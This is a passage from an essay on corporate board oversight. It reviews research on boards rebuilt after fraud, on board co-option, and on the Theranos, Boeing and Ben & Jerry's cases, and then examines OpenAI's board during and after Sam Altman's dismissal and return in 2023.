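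The case for staff who report to the board is promising but less direct. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the overall strength and independence of banks' risk management, so their results don't isolate the effect of reporting lines. Reporting lines probably matter, because directors otherwise depend heavily on managers for information, but none of these studies tests this separately.

Subject knowledge alone has the weakest evidence as a safety measure. Companies with academic directors tend to have more patents and cleaner accounts, while banks with financial experts on their boards tended to take more risk. Knowledge probably does help directors recognize warnings when it is their job to look for them. None of these studies tests that combination of knowledge and responsibility, which OpenAI chose.

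The hospital approach also requires events frequent enough to count. Hospitals treat thousands of patients, so a board can see whether infections rose last quarter, but an AI developer may go years without a catastrophe and still not know how close it came to one. It could count smaller things, such as security breaches, unauthorized actions by its agents, and the days that passed before anyone told the board. Directors could review those numbers at every meeting without a professor present, though they might need one to tell them whether the company was counting the right things.

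## Studies of boards rebuilt after a scandal

OpenAI replaced most of its board after the crisis of November 2023, when outsiders had new reasons to doubt the company. Companies caught falsifying their accounts were in a more similar position than most of the banks and hospitals in the earlier studies. Economists have followed several hundred of these companies to see who joined and left their boards and whether the companies regained trust.

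### Three years to catch up

Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, compared 87 companies, identified by the US Securities and Exchange Commission as having fraudulently manipulated their accounts, with a matched group of other companies. In the year before the fraud came to light, the fraud companies had fewer outside directors, in number and as a percentage of the board. Their audit committees met less often and had fewer financial experts, and their chief executives were more likely to also chair the board.

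Three years after detection, the fraud companies had caught up with the other companies in outside directors, and their audit committees met more often. Even so, the number of analysts following them did not rise, nor did the holdings of institutions such as pension funds. Farber concludes that the companies still had a credibility problem.

Farber's results for share prices were more encouraging. Companies that improved their governance had better returns, even after adjusting for differences in profits, which suggests that investors valued the improvements. But a company's prospects could also have affected whether it was able to improve its governance. Experienced directors would rather join a company that is likely to recover, and one close to collapse may struggle to recruit anybody.

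In *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud* (2006), Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues found the same pattern after a wider range of scandals. They matched 133 American companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001 with companies of similar size in the same industries. The accused companies added outside directors until their boards were much like those of their peers. The researchers argue that the harm from a bad reputation was enough to make the companies change their boards.

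The accused companies' later profits and share returns were also comparable to those of the companies they were paired with, which the paper treats as a sign that better boards had helped to restore their reputations. The share returns are weak evidence for this, because once a price has fallen to reflect a scandal, anyone who buys at the lower price should expect a normal return, whether or not the new directors do any good.

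Some of these companies might have changed their boards anyway. Gupta, Misra and Shi (2018) studied 115 companies charged with backdating stock options, which means recording them as granted on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. The companies enlarged their boards, added independent directors and held more meetings. But similar companies that were not under investigation also held more meetings and made some of the same changes at the top. Without that comparison, changes that were happening across the industry would look like effects of the scandal.

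Regaining trust takes a company much longer than changing its board. For 11 quarters after companies corrected serious accounting irregularities, investors reacted less to their profit announcements than they had before, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2014). Lenders' trust took longer to return. Georgia Tech (2019) reports that the margin companies paid on their loans was 20 to 86 percent higher in the first eight years after they corrected misreported accounts.

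### What companies do to repair a reputation

Companies can announce other changes besides new directors after a scandal. In *Reputation Repair After a Serious Restatement*, Chakravarthy, DeHaan and Rajgopal (2014) searched the press releases of 94 companies that had issued restatements, which are corrections to previously published accounts, and those of a matched group of other companies. They found 1,765 actions that seemed meant to build a reputation. The restating companies took more of these actions after their restatements than the comparison companies did, and their share prices rose more in response.

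The 94 companies made 898 such announcements in the year after their restatements, according to *Ed deHaan*, a Stanford article about the research (Andrews, 2014). They addressed about half to investors and lenders, reporting that they had replaced executives, revised governance or tightened internal controls. They addressed the rest to local communities (216), customers (189) and employees (54).

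The announcements raised share prices by an average of 2 percent, after allowing for market movements. Andrews puts the typical reputational damage from an accounting scandal at about 27 percent of the share price. The companies made between nine and ten announcements each. If each one added 2 percent, a share that had fallen from $100 to $73 would recover to about $88. A company couldn't count on this recovery, because the average covers very different actions and companies choose when to announce them. The average also doesn't show the separate effect of appointing a new director.

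Investors also reacted more strongly to profit announcements from the companies that had done the most repair work, which suggests they had started to believe the figures again.

Cooley's *Post-Restatement Rebuilding Actions* found that companies mostly chose cheap actions, such as charitable donations and longer warranties. Share buybacks and special dividends were the rarest and raised the share price most, by more than 3 percent. But these give investors cash, so they might please investors even at a company with no scandal. A company gives up very little by appointing a director who can't refuse anything the managers want, so such an appointment belongs with the donations and warranties.

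Companies also choose repairs to suit the people whose trust they want to regain. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, studied what companies did after data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events. After breaches, companies improved their computer security. After both kinds of event, they gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years. Major government contractors increased their political contributions more than other companies did, especially after regulatory violations. A company might likewise appoint a former official to mend relations with the government, although these results concern donations, not board seats.

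### Why directors leave

Outside directors are more likely to leave after an accounting scandal. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed 409 companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001. Over the next three years, director turnover was 48 percent at companies that had to lower their reported earnings, compared with 33 percent at companies with similar performance.

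Marcel and Cowen (2014), in *Cleaning house or jumping ship?*, used departures after 63 frauds to weigh two explanations for why directors leave. The board may push them out to restore the company's standing and keep the businesses and investors it depends on, or they may leave to protect their own reputations and careers.

These explanations imply that different directors will leave. A board trying to rescue the company would want to keep a director with valuable contacts, but that director may have the most to lose by staying and could easily find another seat. Saeed and Riaz's *Women Directors’ Turnover Following Financial Misconduct* (2022) places Marcel and Cowen's paper among studies that emphasize what directors bring to a company, including advice, connections and legitimacy. Research that treats directors mainly as monitors puts more weight on their failure to prevent the misconduct.

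Other evidence supports both explanations. *Mechanisms of Board Turnover* (Efthymiou, 2014) reports that after companies disclosed which directors had been involved in backdating, more of those directors resigned or were not renominated. That looks like discipline, and even a resignation can be forced. But Boivie, Graffin and Pollock (2012) argue that most directors leave voluntarily or by mutual consent.

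The best evidence that directors protect themselves comes from departures before any scandal. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) found that after outside directors left unexpectedly, companies did worse and were more likely to restate their earnings or face a fraud lawsuit. The boards could hardly have been removing these directors in response to a scandal that nobody knew about yet, so the directors may have left because they expected trouble.

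This is a particular concern with former officials and professors. Many spent decades building a reputation outside the company, and their outside income leaves them free to object but also free to leave quietly when objecting would do more good. The directors who lost their seats at OpenAI in 2023 fit neither explanation well, since they left after losing a fight with the chief executive.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

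A count of outside directors treats someone who hired the chief executive the same as someone the chief executive helped to choose. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, separate the two. They call a director "co-opted" if that person joined the board after the chief executive took office, even if the director is formally independent. Their measure is a simple fraction:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

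If six of a board's ten directors joined after the chief executive, its co-option is 0.6. The measure is meant to reflect the loyalty these directors may feel to a chief executive who had a say in their appointment.

Coles and colleagues applied the measure to companies in the S&P 1500 from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69 percent of directors were independent and 47 percent were co-opted. During a chief executive's tenure, the co-opted percentage rose while the independent percentage stayed about the same. A board could look equally independent every year while the chief executive gained influence over it.

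The table shows the change associated with a 0.32 rise in co-option, which is about three seats on a board of ten. The last column shows the results of a natural experiment.

| Outcome | With 0.32 more co-option | Natural experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal | About two-thirds weaker | Weaker, but significant only at the 10 percent level |
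| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Higher |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, not significant | No significant effect |
| Spending on buildings and equipment | 3% higher | No significant effect |

The result on dismissals is the most relevant to accountability, but it relies on a rough definition. Companies often describe a firing as a voluntary departure, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed.

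Formal independence made little difference to chief executives' dismissals or pay. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weaker oversight, much like other co-opted directors. Those already on the board when the chief executive arrived were associated with lower chief executive pay and a closer link between poor returns and dismissal.

The natural experiment used the same stock exchange rules as Duchin and colleagues' study of outside directors. Companies that fell short of the rules complied by adding new directors, who counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. A rule that requires a company to appoint outsiders can still leave the chief executive with a say in which ones. Although these companies had more independent directors on paper, the effects on pay and dismissals still pointed toward weaker oversight.

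Co-opted boards may also have advantages. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links them to more innovation, possibly because chief executives take more chances when they are less likely to be fired for a failure. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* notes that a weak link between pay and performance can also be interpreted as encouraging innovation. Job security could help AI safety by letting a chief executive delay a launch while competitors go ahead, or hurt it by letting them take a risk that a stricter board would have refused.

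The measure matters at OpenAI because Sam Altman outlasted the board that tried to remove him. Co-option normally rises gradually as older directors retire, but when a chief executive survives a dismissal, most of the board can change within months. The directors who were willing to dismiss him leave, and their replacements know that the attempt failed and that those directors lost their seats. Every director OpenAI has added since the crisis counts as co-opted.

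However, the measure can be misleading because it records only when directors joined. Helen Toner also counts as co-opted, because she joined OpenAI's board two years after Altman became chief executive, but she voted to dismiss him. Anthropic's chief executive is a founder, so every outside director there counts as co-opted, even those the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected.

Coles and colleagues acknowledge that chief executives have much less influence when rebellious shareholders nominate the candidates. The same should be true when departing directors, investors or a regulator insist on a particular person. To judge whether a director is really co-opted, we would need to know who proposed them and who could have rejected them.

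### Regaining trust and changing conduct

Most of these studies measure how much outsiders trust a company, using share prices, loan margins and the number of analysts following it. That trust can return without the company behaving any better, or lag years behind a real improvement. Almost all of Chakravarthy and colleagues' results measure trust. For example, investors who react more strongly to a profit figure have more faith in it, but the figure may be no more accurate than before.

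Farber measured trust and changes inside the companies, such as more frequent audit committee meetings. Those changes could improve conduct, but a committee can meet more often without catching more errors. A better test would be to count how many of the companies falsified their accounts again. Marcel and Cowen's data on departures don't show whether conduct improved either, since directors can leave without the company changing how it operates.

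Coles and colleagues measured only the board's conduct toward the chief executive. Their results cover pay, dismissals and spending, and a board could be strict about all three and still approve a dangerous product.

In *Voluntary vs. Forced Financial Restatements*, Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and Varma studied conduct closer to what matters for safety, namely whether companies disclose their own errors. Among companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2002, those with more independent boards and audit committees were more likely to have done so voluntarily. The boards may not have caused this, because honest managers may prefer independent directors. But an AI developer could similarly record how many of its safety failures it disclosed before an outsider found them. Outsiders could then check whether that number rose after new directors joined.

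## Case histories: Theranos, Boeing, and Ben and Jerry's

Statistics about hundreds of boards rarely show what a particular director knew or whether the board voted, but lawsuits and official investigations sometimes do. They have produced unusually full accounts of the boards of the blood-testing company Theranos, the aircraft maker Boeing and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Theranos and Boeing had well-known former officials as directors. Ben & Jerry's is included because its independent directors could overrule the company's owner.

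We know so much about these boards because something went wrong. A crash that a director prevents doesn't lead to a lawsuit, so famous cases are mostly failures. They can still show that a certain kind of board can fail, and whether the problem was information, understanding, willingness or power, but not how often such boards fail or whether other directors would have done better. Former officials sit on the boards of many companies that deal with the government, and most of those companies never have a disaster like Boeing's.

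### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford at 19 and founded Theranos in 2003. She said its device could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion.

Theranos's directors around that time included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former secretary of defense William Perry, former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, retired Marine general James Mattis, and Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who had led the Navy. Frist had been a transplant surgeon, and another director, William Foege, was an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but none of these directors specialized in laboratory testing.

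Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor of chemical engineering who had taught Holmes, became one of Theranos's first directors and also worked for the company as a paid adviser. His support gave a teenage founder scientific credibility. Phyllis Gardner, a professor at Stanford's medical school, had told Holmes that an early version of her idea wouldn't work. Holmes chose the professor who believed in her. Any founder can do the same, so an academic's presence on a board is weak evidence that the science is sound.

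In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Holmes and Theranos of raising more than $700 million through fraud. According to its complaint, Theranos ran only about a dozen kinds of test on its own device and used other manufacturers' machines for most patients' tests. It had falsely told investors that the US military was using its technology in Afghanistan. It had also projected revenue of more than $100 million for 2014, but took in little more than $100,000. Holmes settled with the commission without admitting or denying the accusations. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

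Mattis testified at Holmes's trial. He had met her while he was running US military operations in the Middle East, had wanted the armed forces to try the device, and joined the board in 2013 after he retired. He said he had relied on Holmes for information about the technology, and had believed the company was using its own device for its tests until press reports in 2015 suggested otherwise. Investors heard the false claim about Afghanistan, which a general might have been well placed to question, but it isn't clear that the directors heard it.

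The directors could have asked for the Theranos device to be compared with an ordinary laboratory machine on the same patients' blood, or hired an outside specialist to inspect the laboratory. Federal inspectors visited Theranos's California laboratory in the autumn of 2015, after a former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to their agency. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that problems at the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The inspectors were less distinguished than the board, but they knew how a laboratory should work and could examine its records.

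At least one director received a warning. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos, saw the device fail quality checks, and told his grandfather in 2014. Cheung testified that she had also taken her concerns to Shultz, but he believed Holmes. He was in his nineties, had no training in laboratory science, and had to weigh the word of two junior employees against that of a founder whom many of his friends admired. Several of the directors knew one another through the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, so the others' presence may have reassured each of them.

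Even a director who had believed the warning would have struggled to act on it. John Carreyrou, a reporter who exposed the fraud, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Holmes's shares carried 100 votes each from late 2013, giving her more than 99 percent of the shareholders' votes. She could therefore replace any director. Carreyrou also reports that Shultz later testified that the board never took votes, because Holmes was going to do whatever she decided.

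The board hadn't always been so weak. Carreyrou writes that in 2008, before the statesmen joined, the directors learned that Holmes had given them exaggerated revenue forecasts and decided to replace her as chief executive. They had the power to do so but lost their nerve, and she talked them out of it in a meeting that lasted about two hours. The two executives who had warned the board soon lost their jobs.

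By 2014 every step had failed to some extent, so it is hard to say which failure mattered most. Better knowledge of laboratories would probably have led someone to the fraud sooner, but it wouldn't have given that person the votes to stop it. A former secretary of state could still have resigned publicly, which would have badly damaged a company that depended so much on its directors' names. None of them did so before the press exposed the problems. In 2016, Theranos recruited several leading laboratory specialists as advisers, not directors.

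### Boeing and the duty of oversight

Boeing's directors had much more power than Theranos's. No founder controlled the votes, and the board could dismiss the chief executive, as it did in December 2019.

By then two of the company's new 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover. Four of the 13 directors at the time of the first crash were former officials. Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Kenneth Duberstein had been Ronald Reagan's chief of staff, and Caroline Kennedy had been ambassador to Japan. Susan Schwab, a former US trade representative, was also a professor of public policy.

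These appointments make sense for a company that sells weapons to the Pentagon and airliners to foreign governments. The directors' experience is less obviously useful for finding a flaw in flight software, although Giambastiani had commanded a nuclear submarine, where small mistakes can kill everyone aboard.

Boeing's shareholders sued the directors in Delaware for failing in their duty of oversight. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or if they have such a system and knowingly ignore its warnings.

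A director who tried to oversee the company but did it badly hasn't breached the duty of oversight, because shareholders have to show bad faith. Delaware judges have called this one of the hardest claims in corporate law to win. It became somewhat easier in 2019, when the state's supreme court let a suit go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court reasoned that food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream, and that the board had no system for overseeing food safety.

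Shareholders can bring these suits only on the company's behalf, for harm to the company. Families of people killed in the crashes had to bring other kinds of lawsuits.

In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against Boeing's directors to proceed (*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The shareholders had used their right to inspect company records to obtain more than 630,000 pages. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that safety wasn't a regular item on the agenda of the full board or of the audit committee, which oversaw risk in general. They also alleged that managers had no instructions to report safety problems to the board, and mostly told it about production schedules and costs.

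Boeing's board first met to discuss the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, in an optional telephone call. According to the Court of Chancery, the directors treated the crash largely as a public relations and legal problem. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished, and the second crash happened the next month.

Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the ruling as one of a series in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster. In this ruling, the court decided only whether the case could continue, and it had to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations were true. No trial ever tested the allegations, but they came mostly from Boeing's own documents, which makes them much stronger than ordinary accusations.

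The Boeing case is mainly about a lack of information, which the directors could have fixed themselves. Nothing in the case suggests that managers would have refused to report on safety every quarter if the board had told them to, whereas the founder of Theranos would probably have resisted a demand for laboratory records. According to the allegations, Boeing's board never asked for such reports, even though it included an experienced admiral and three other former officials. It also included airline and power company executives who had experience with dangerous equipment, so this weakness isn't peculiar to former officials.

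### What Boeing changed

The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid the full amount to Boeing. Nobody admitted wrongdoing. The settlement required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and to keep at least three such directors on the board. Boeing also had to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who inspect aircraft on the government's behalf, and to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate.

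Some of the changes began before the settlement. In August 2019 the board created an Aerospace Safety Committee and made Giambastiani its chair. He had been a director since 2009, throughout the development of the 737 MAX. Two months later the company added another retired admiral, John Richardson, to the board and the committee. Few former officials had more relevant experience than Richardson, who had led the Navy and, before that, its nuclear reactor program, which has an excellent safety record.

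On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to fix some rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The workers left no record of the removal. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for giving factory workers inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

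Boeing responded by hiring a third retired admiral, Kirkland Donald, to review its quality controls. Donald, who had also run the naval reactor program, advised the chief executive and had no vote on the board.

After the crashes, Congress ordered a panel of outside experts, which gave the Federal Aviation Administration a report with 53 recommendations in February 2024. The panel had started work almost a year before the accident, so hindsight about the missing bolts doesn't explain its criticisms. It found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

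The new committee may have prevented accidents that nobody knows about, and the 2024 accident came from a factory mistake, not a design flaw like the one that caused the fatal crashes. But the committee's members could discuss only the problems that reached them, and Boeing had done more to help directors understand warnings than to help workers report problems. A retired admiral on the board is unlikely to find out about a missing bolt if a mechanic is afraid to report it, or if nobody writes down that a part was removed.

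AI developers incorporated in Delaware have the same duty, and the safety of a company's main product is a central risk. But the duty sets a low minimum. A board with a safety committee and regular reports from managers would probably satisfy it, even if the reports left out what the directors most needed to know.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's had a different problem. Its independent directors knew what they objected to and were very willing to object.

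Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to an unusual arrangement that would protect the ice cream maker's progressive social mission from its new owner. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe how the agreement divided the company's powers:

| Matter | Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
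| Board seats | Nine of 11; they chose their own successors | Two, including the chief executive |
| Social mission | Primary responsibility, working with the chief executive | Could not prevent the board from doing its job |
| Brand | Could block licenses and other uses that damaged it | Day-to-day use, through the chief executive |
| Company giving | Divided the money among recipients | Provided the money |
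| Finances and operations | None | Primary responsibility |
| Chief executive | Consultation | Appointed |

For about twenty years the two sides kept their arguments private. In 2018 Anuradha Mittal, who ran a research and advocacy nonprofit, became chair of the board. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there, and Israeli law apparently barred him from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements.

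On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors hadn't agreed to that line and didn't control the company's website, so they sent their own statement to NBC News.

Politicians and investors turned against Unilever. At least six US states decided to sell their pension funds' Unilever shares, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the Israeli business, including the Hebrew brand name and the right to register an Arabic one. He had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his license, and the directors' attempt to withhold it led to a settlement that let him sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely without their approval.

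The Ben and Jerry's directors sued Unilever in July 2022, and the two sides settled that December. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would select, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise support the farmers. The directors went back to court in 2024, alleging among other things that Unilever hadn't kept these promises.

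In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. During the move, Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on the terms of Ben and Jerry's directors. The limit counted years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned because they wouldn't sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

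In August 2026 a federal judge threw out seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that the merger agreement didn't let the directors sue on the company's behalf, including over who joined or left the board. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missing payments on their own behalf.

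Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace its charitable foundation. A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Ben Cohen, a co-founder, thinks Magnum added the directors improperly to weaken the company's independence.

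Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports Magnum's claim that she was abusive and created a toxic culture. If the courts accept Magnum's account, the arrangement might have lasted longer under a different chair.

### Can guardians defeat their own mission?

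Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, use this history to criticize boards they call "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors put up the money, but the guardians choose their own successors and can sacrifice profit for a social purpose. Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians may do too much, which adds to the usual complaint that they will do too little because the company needs investors, partners and a happy founder.

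Fried and Reiter argue that shareholders can judge ordinary directors by the company's profits and replace them, but a purpose such as benefiting society has no agreed measure, so nobody can write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it. If investors can't remove them either, the guardians answer only to themselves. They might then harm the investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk" and say that it has materialized at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, two of the three companies that have tried the arrangement. They count OpenAI because of Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. The third company, Anthropic, lets a large enough majority of shareholders remove its trustees' powers, which they think makes a similar collapse much less likely.

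A badly planned intervention can leave a mission worse off, but Ben & Jerry's is hard to accept as a clear example. Zinger's ice cream would have stayed on sale in the territories if the directors had done nothing, so although they lost a veto and some control of the brand, their defeat didn't bring the ice cream to new places. The directors also won money for causes they cared about, though they later had to sue for some of it.

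The harm to investors is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value over a very short period in July 2021, but acknowledge that it published disappointing financial results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Over a longer period, more unrelated causes, such as rising costs, can affect market value, so the larger figure is weaker evidence of the boycott's effect. The chief executive's departure also followed other troubles, including a failed attempt to buy a large healthcare business.

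The sample is also small. If each company with such guardians had only a 30 percent chance of a serious failure, and their fates were independent, we would still see at least two failures among three companies about 22 percent of the time. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians will always fail, and they note that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for two decades. A count of failed companies leaves this out, because a board that collapses after twenty years counts the same as one that collapses in its first month.

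The choice of companies also affects the result. Fried and Reiter exclude Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which have outside investors and a controlling trust or foundation, because those owners' missions are mostly compatible with making money. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of severe conflicts, but it makes failure more likely in the sample than among companies with a mission and an unusual owner in general. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is relevant, especially since much of the evidence comes from the two sides' legal filings.

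*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Ben & Jerry's case. It argues that the arrangement exposed the mission to an unchecked parent company with different motives. On this view, Ben & Jerry's needed stronger protection from its owner, whereas Fried and Reiter would give investors a way to remove the guardians.

The facts fit the law review's account of power better. The directors could object to a license, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the staff, the website and the money. Unilever got around their decision within a year, and its successor removed them from the board. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years, and that the legality of removing them was still in dispute. On either account, the directors failed because they lacked power. They may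 also have overestimated their power or, as Fried and Reiter suggest, cared more about taking a stand than about winning.

Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two AI developers may do society little good, because competitors will take any profitable opportunity that a cautious company gives up. This objection is strong when a board refuses a product that a rival can soon launch, but weaker when the board prevents an accident with its own company's model, since a rival's launch doesn't undo that.

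Even a failed revolt shows the owner that the next one could be expensive, and guardians, like other directors, may also have influence that never becomes public. Ben & Jerry's provides one possible example. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say they objected because closing it would hurt the local economy, and that Unilever backed down. The public learned of this from the complaint they filed against Unilever in 2022, in which they had every reason to stress their past influence. If they had stayed on good terms with Unilever, there might be no public account of it.

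## What OpenAI's board has done since 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four had lost their seats. The episode is the best documented in the board's history because many of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

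A nonprofit controlled the whole company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no votes on its board. Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Helen Toner, the policy researcher from Georgetown; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, held the other two seats. Will Hurd, the former congressman, had left a few months earlier, so the board had a university researcher but no former official.

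### What the directors knew

Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes several times.

The evidence that led to the dismissal came from inside the company. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. Most of its evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the technology chief. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until the board no longer had a majority friendly to Altman.

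The outside directors had therefore been useful before they voted, because senior staff could take complaints about the chief executive to them. For that purpose, it probably mattered more that Toner didn't work for him than that she knew about AI policy.

At the 2026 trial, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her a model could skip an internal safety review, Harrison Dupré reported. McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the model GPT-4 Turbo, and she described a "culture of lying" among OpenAI's leaders, according to a trial report carried by Sarkariforms. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk had called as a witness, a hypothetical question about similar conduct. Schizer said that a board couldn't accept it but took no view on the facts, Piedmont Exedra reported.

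Murati and McCauley had both fallen out with Altman, but each described him under oath as misleading colleagues about how OpenAI launched a model. That should worry a director even if the model turned out to be harmless, because the board depends on internal reviews to find out about harmful models.

### Why they lost

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but almost no support. They said in their announcement that he had not been candid with them, but gave no examples. Murati, whom they made interim chief executive, soon wanted him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

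Many employees had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But some people who cared about safety also wanted Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that his return had seemed the best way to stop the company from disintegrating, according to Sarkariforms.

The directors could still have refused. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over, and that Toner was the most supportive. The talks failed, and without a deal the directors risked controlling a company with very few employees left. Fried and Reiter count the episode as one of their two examples of mission guardians failing.

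An academic director's freedom to publish is part of what makes them independent, but a chief executive can treat their publications as disloyalty. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board.

Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, which is a decent argument for appointing people who have run large institutions. A retired general or cabinet secretary would probably have asked who would run the company immediately after Altman's dismissal and whether anyone had spoken to Microsoft. Such a person might also have advised against dismissing Altman at all, and we can't tell which effect would have been larger.

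The trial didn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, and the firing was only part of the background. The jury took less than two hours to decide against Musk, according to Ostrovsky (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

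### The WilmerHale review

The settlement that brought Altman back also led to an investigation. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

According to the summary, the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. The cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The directors had dismissed him quickly, without warning important partners or giving him a chance to respond. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

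This is one of the few decisions at OpenAI in which a former official's part is public, and it favored the chief executive. Taylor and Summers had reasons to hope for this result, since they had joined through the same agreement that restored Altman, and a finding against him would have restarted the crisis. However, a finding that the old board was entitled to act would be unlikely in a simple whitewash. Outsiders can't tell whether it was one because OpenAI released only its own summary.

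The summary's statement about safety may still be accurate, though it is hard to reconcile with the later testimony. If Altman misled Murati about a safety review, the directors could have objected more to the dishonesty than to the risk from the model.

Toner and McCauley said after the review that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable in a chief executive. In May 2024 they argued in *The Economist* that AI companies couldn't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. But D'Angelo was the only remaining director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Altman had good reason to be open with the new directors, so Taylor and Summers's experience is weak evidence of how he had treated the old board.

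The new board made some changes that could help warnings reach it. It set up a whistleblower hotline, strengthened the policy on conflicts of interest and created more committees.

### How the safety committee got its powers
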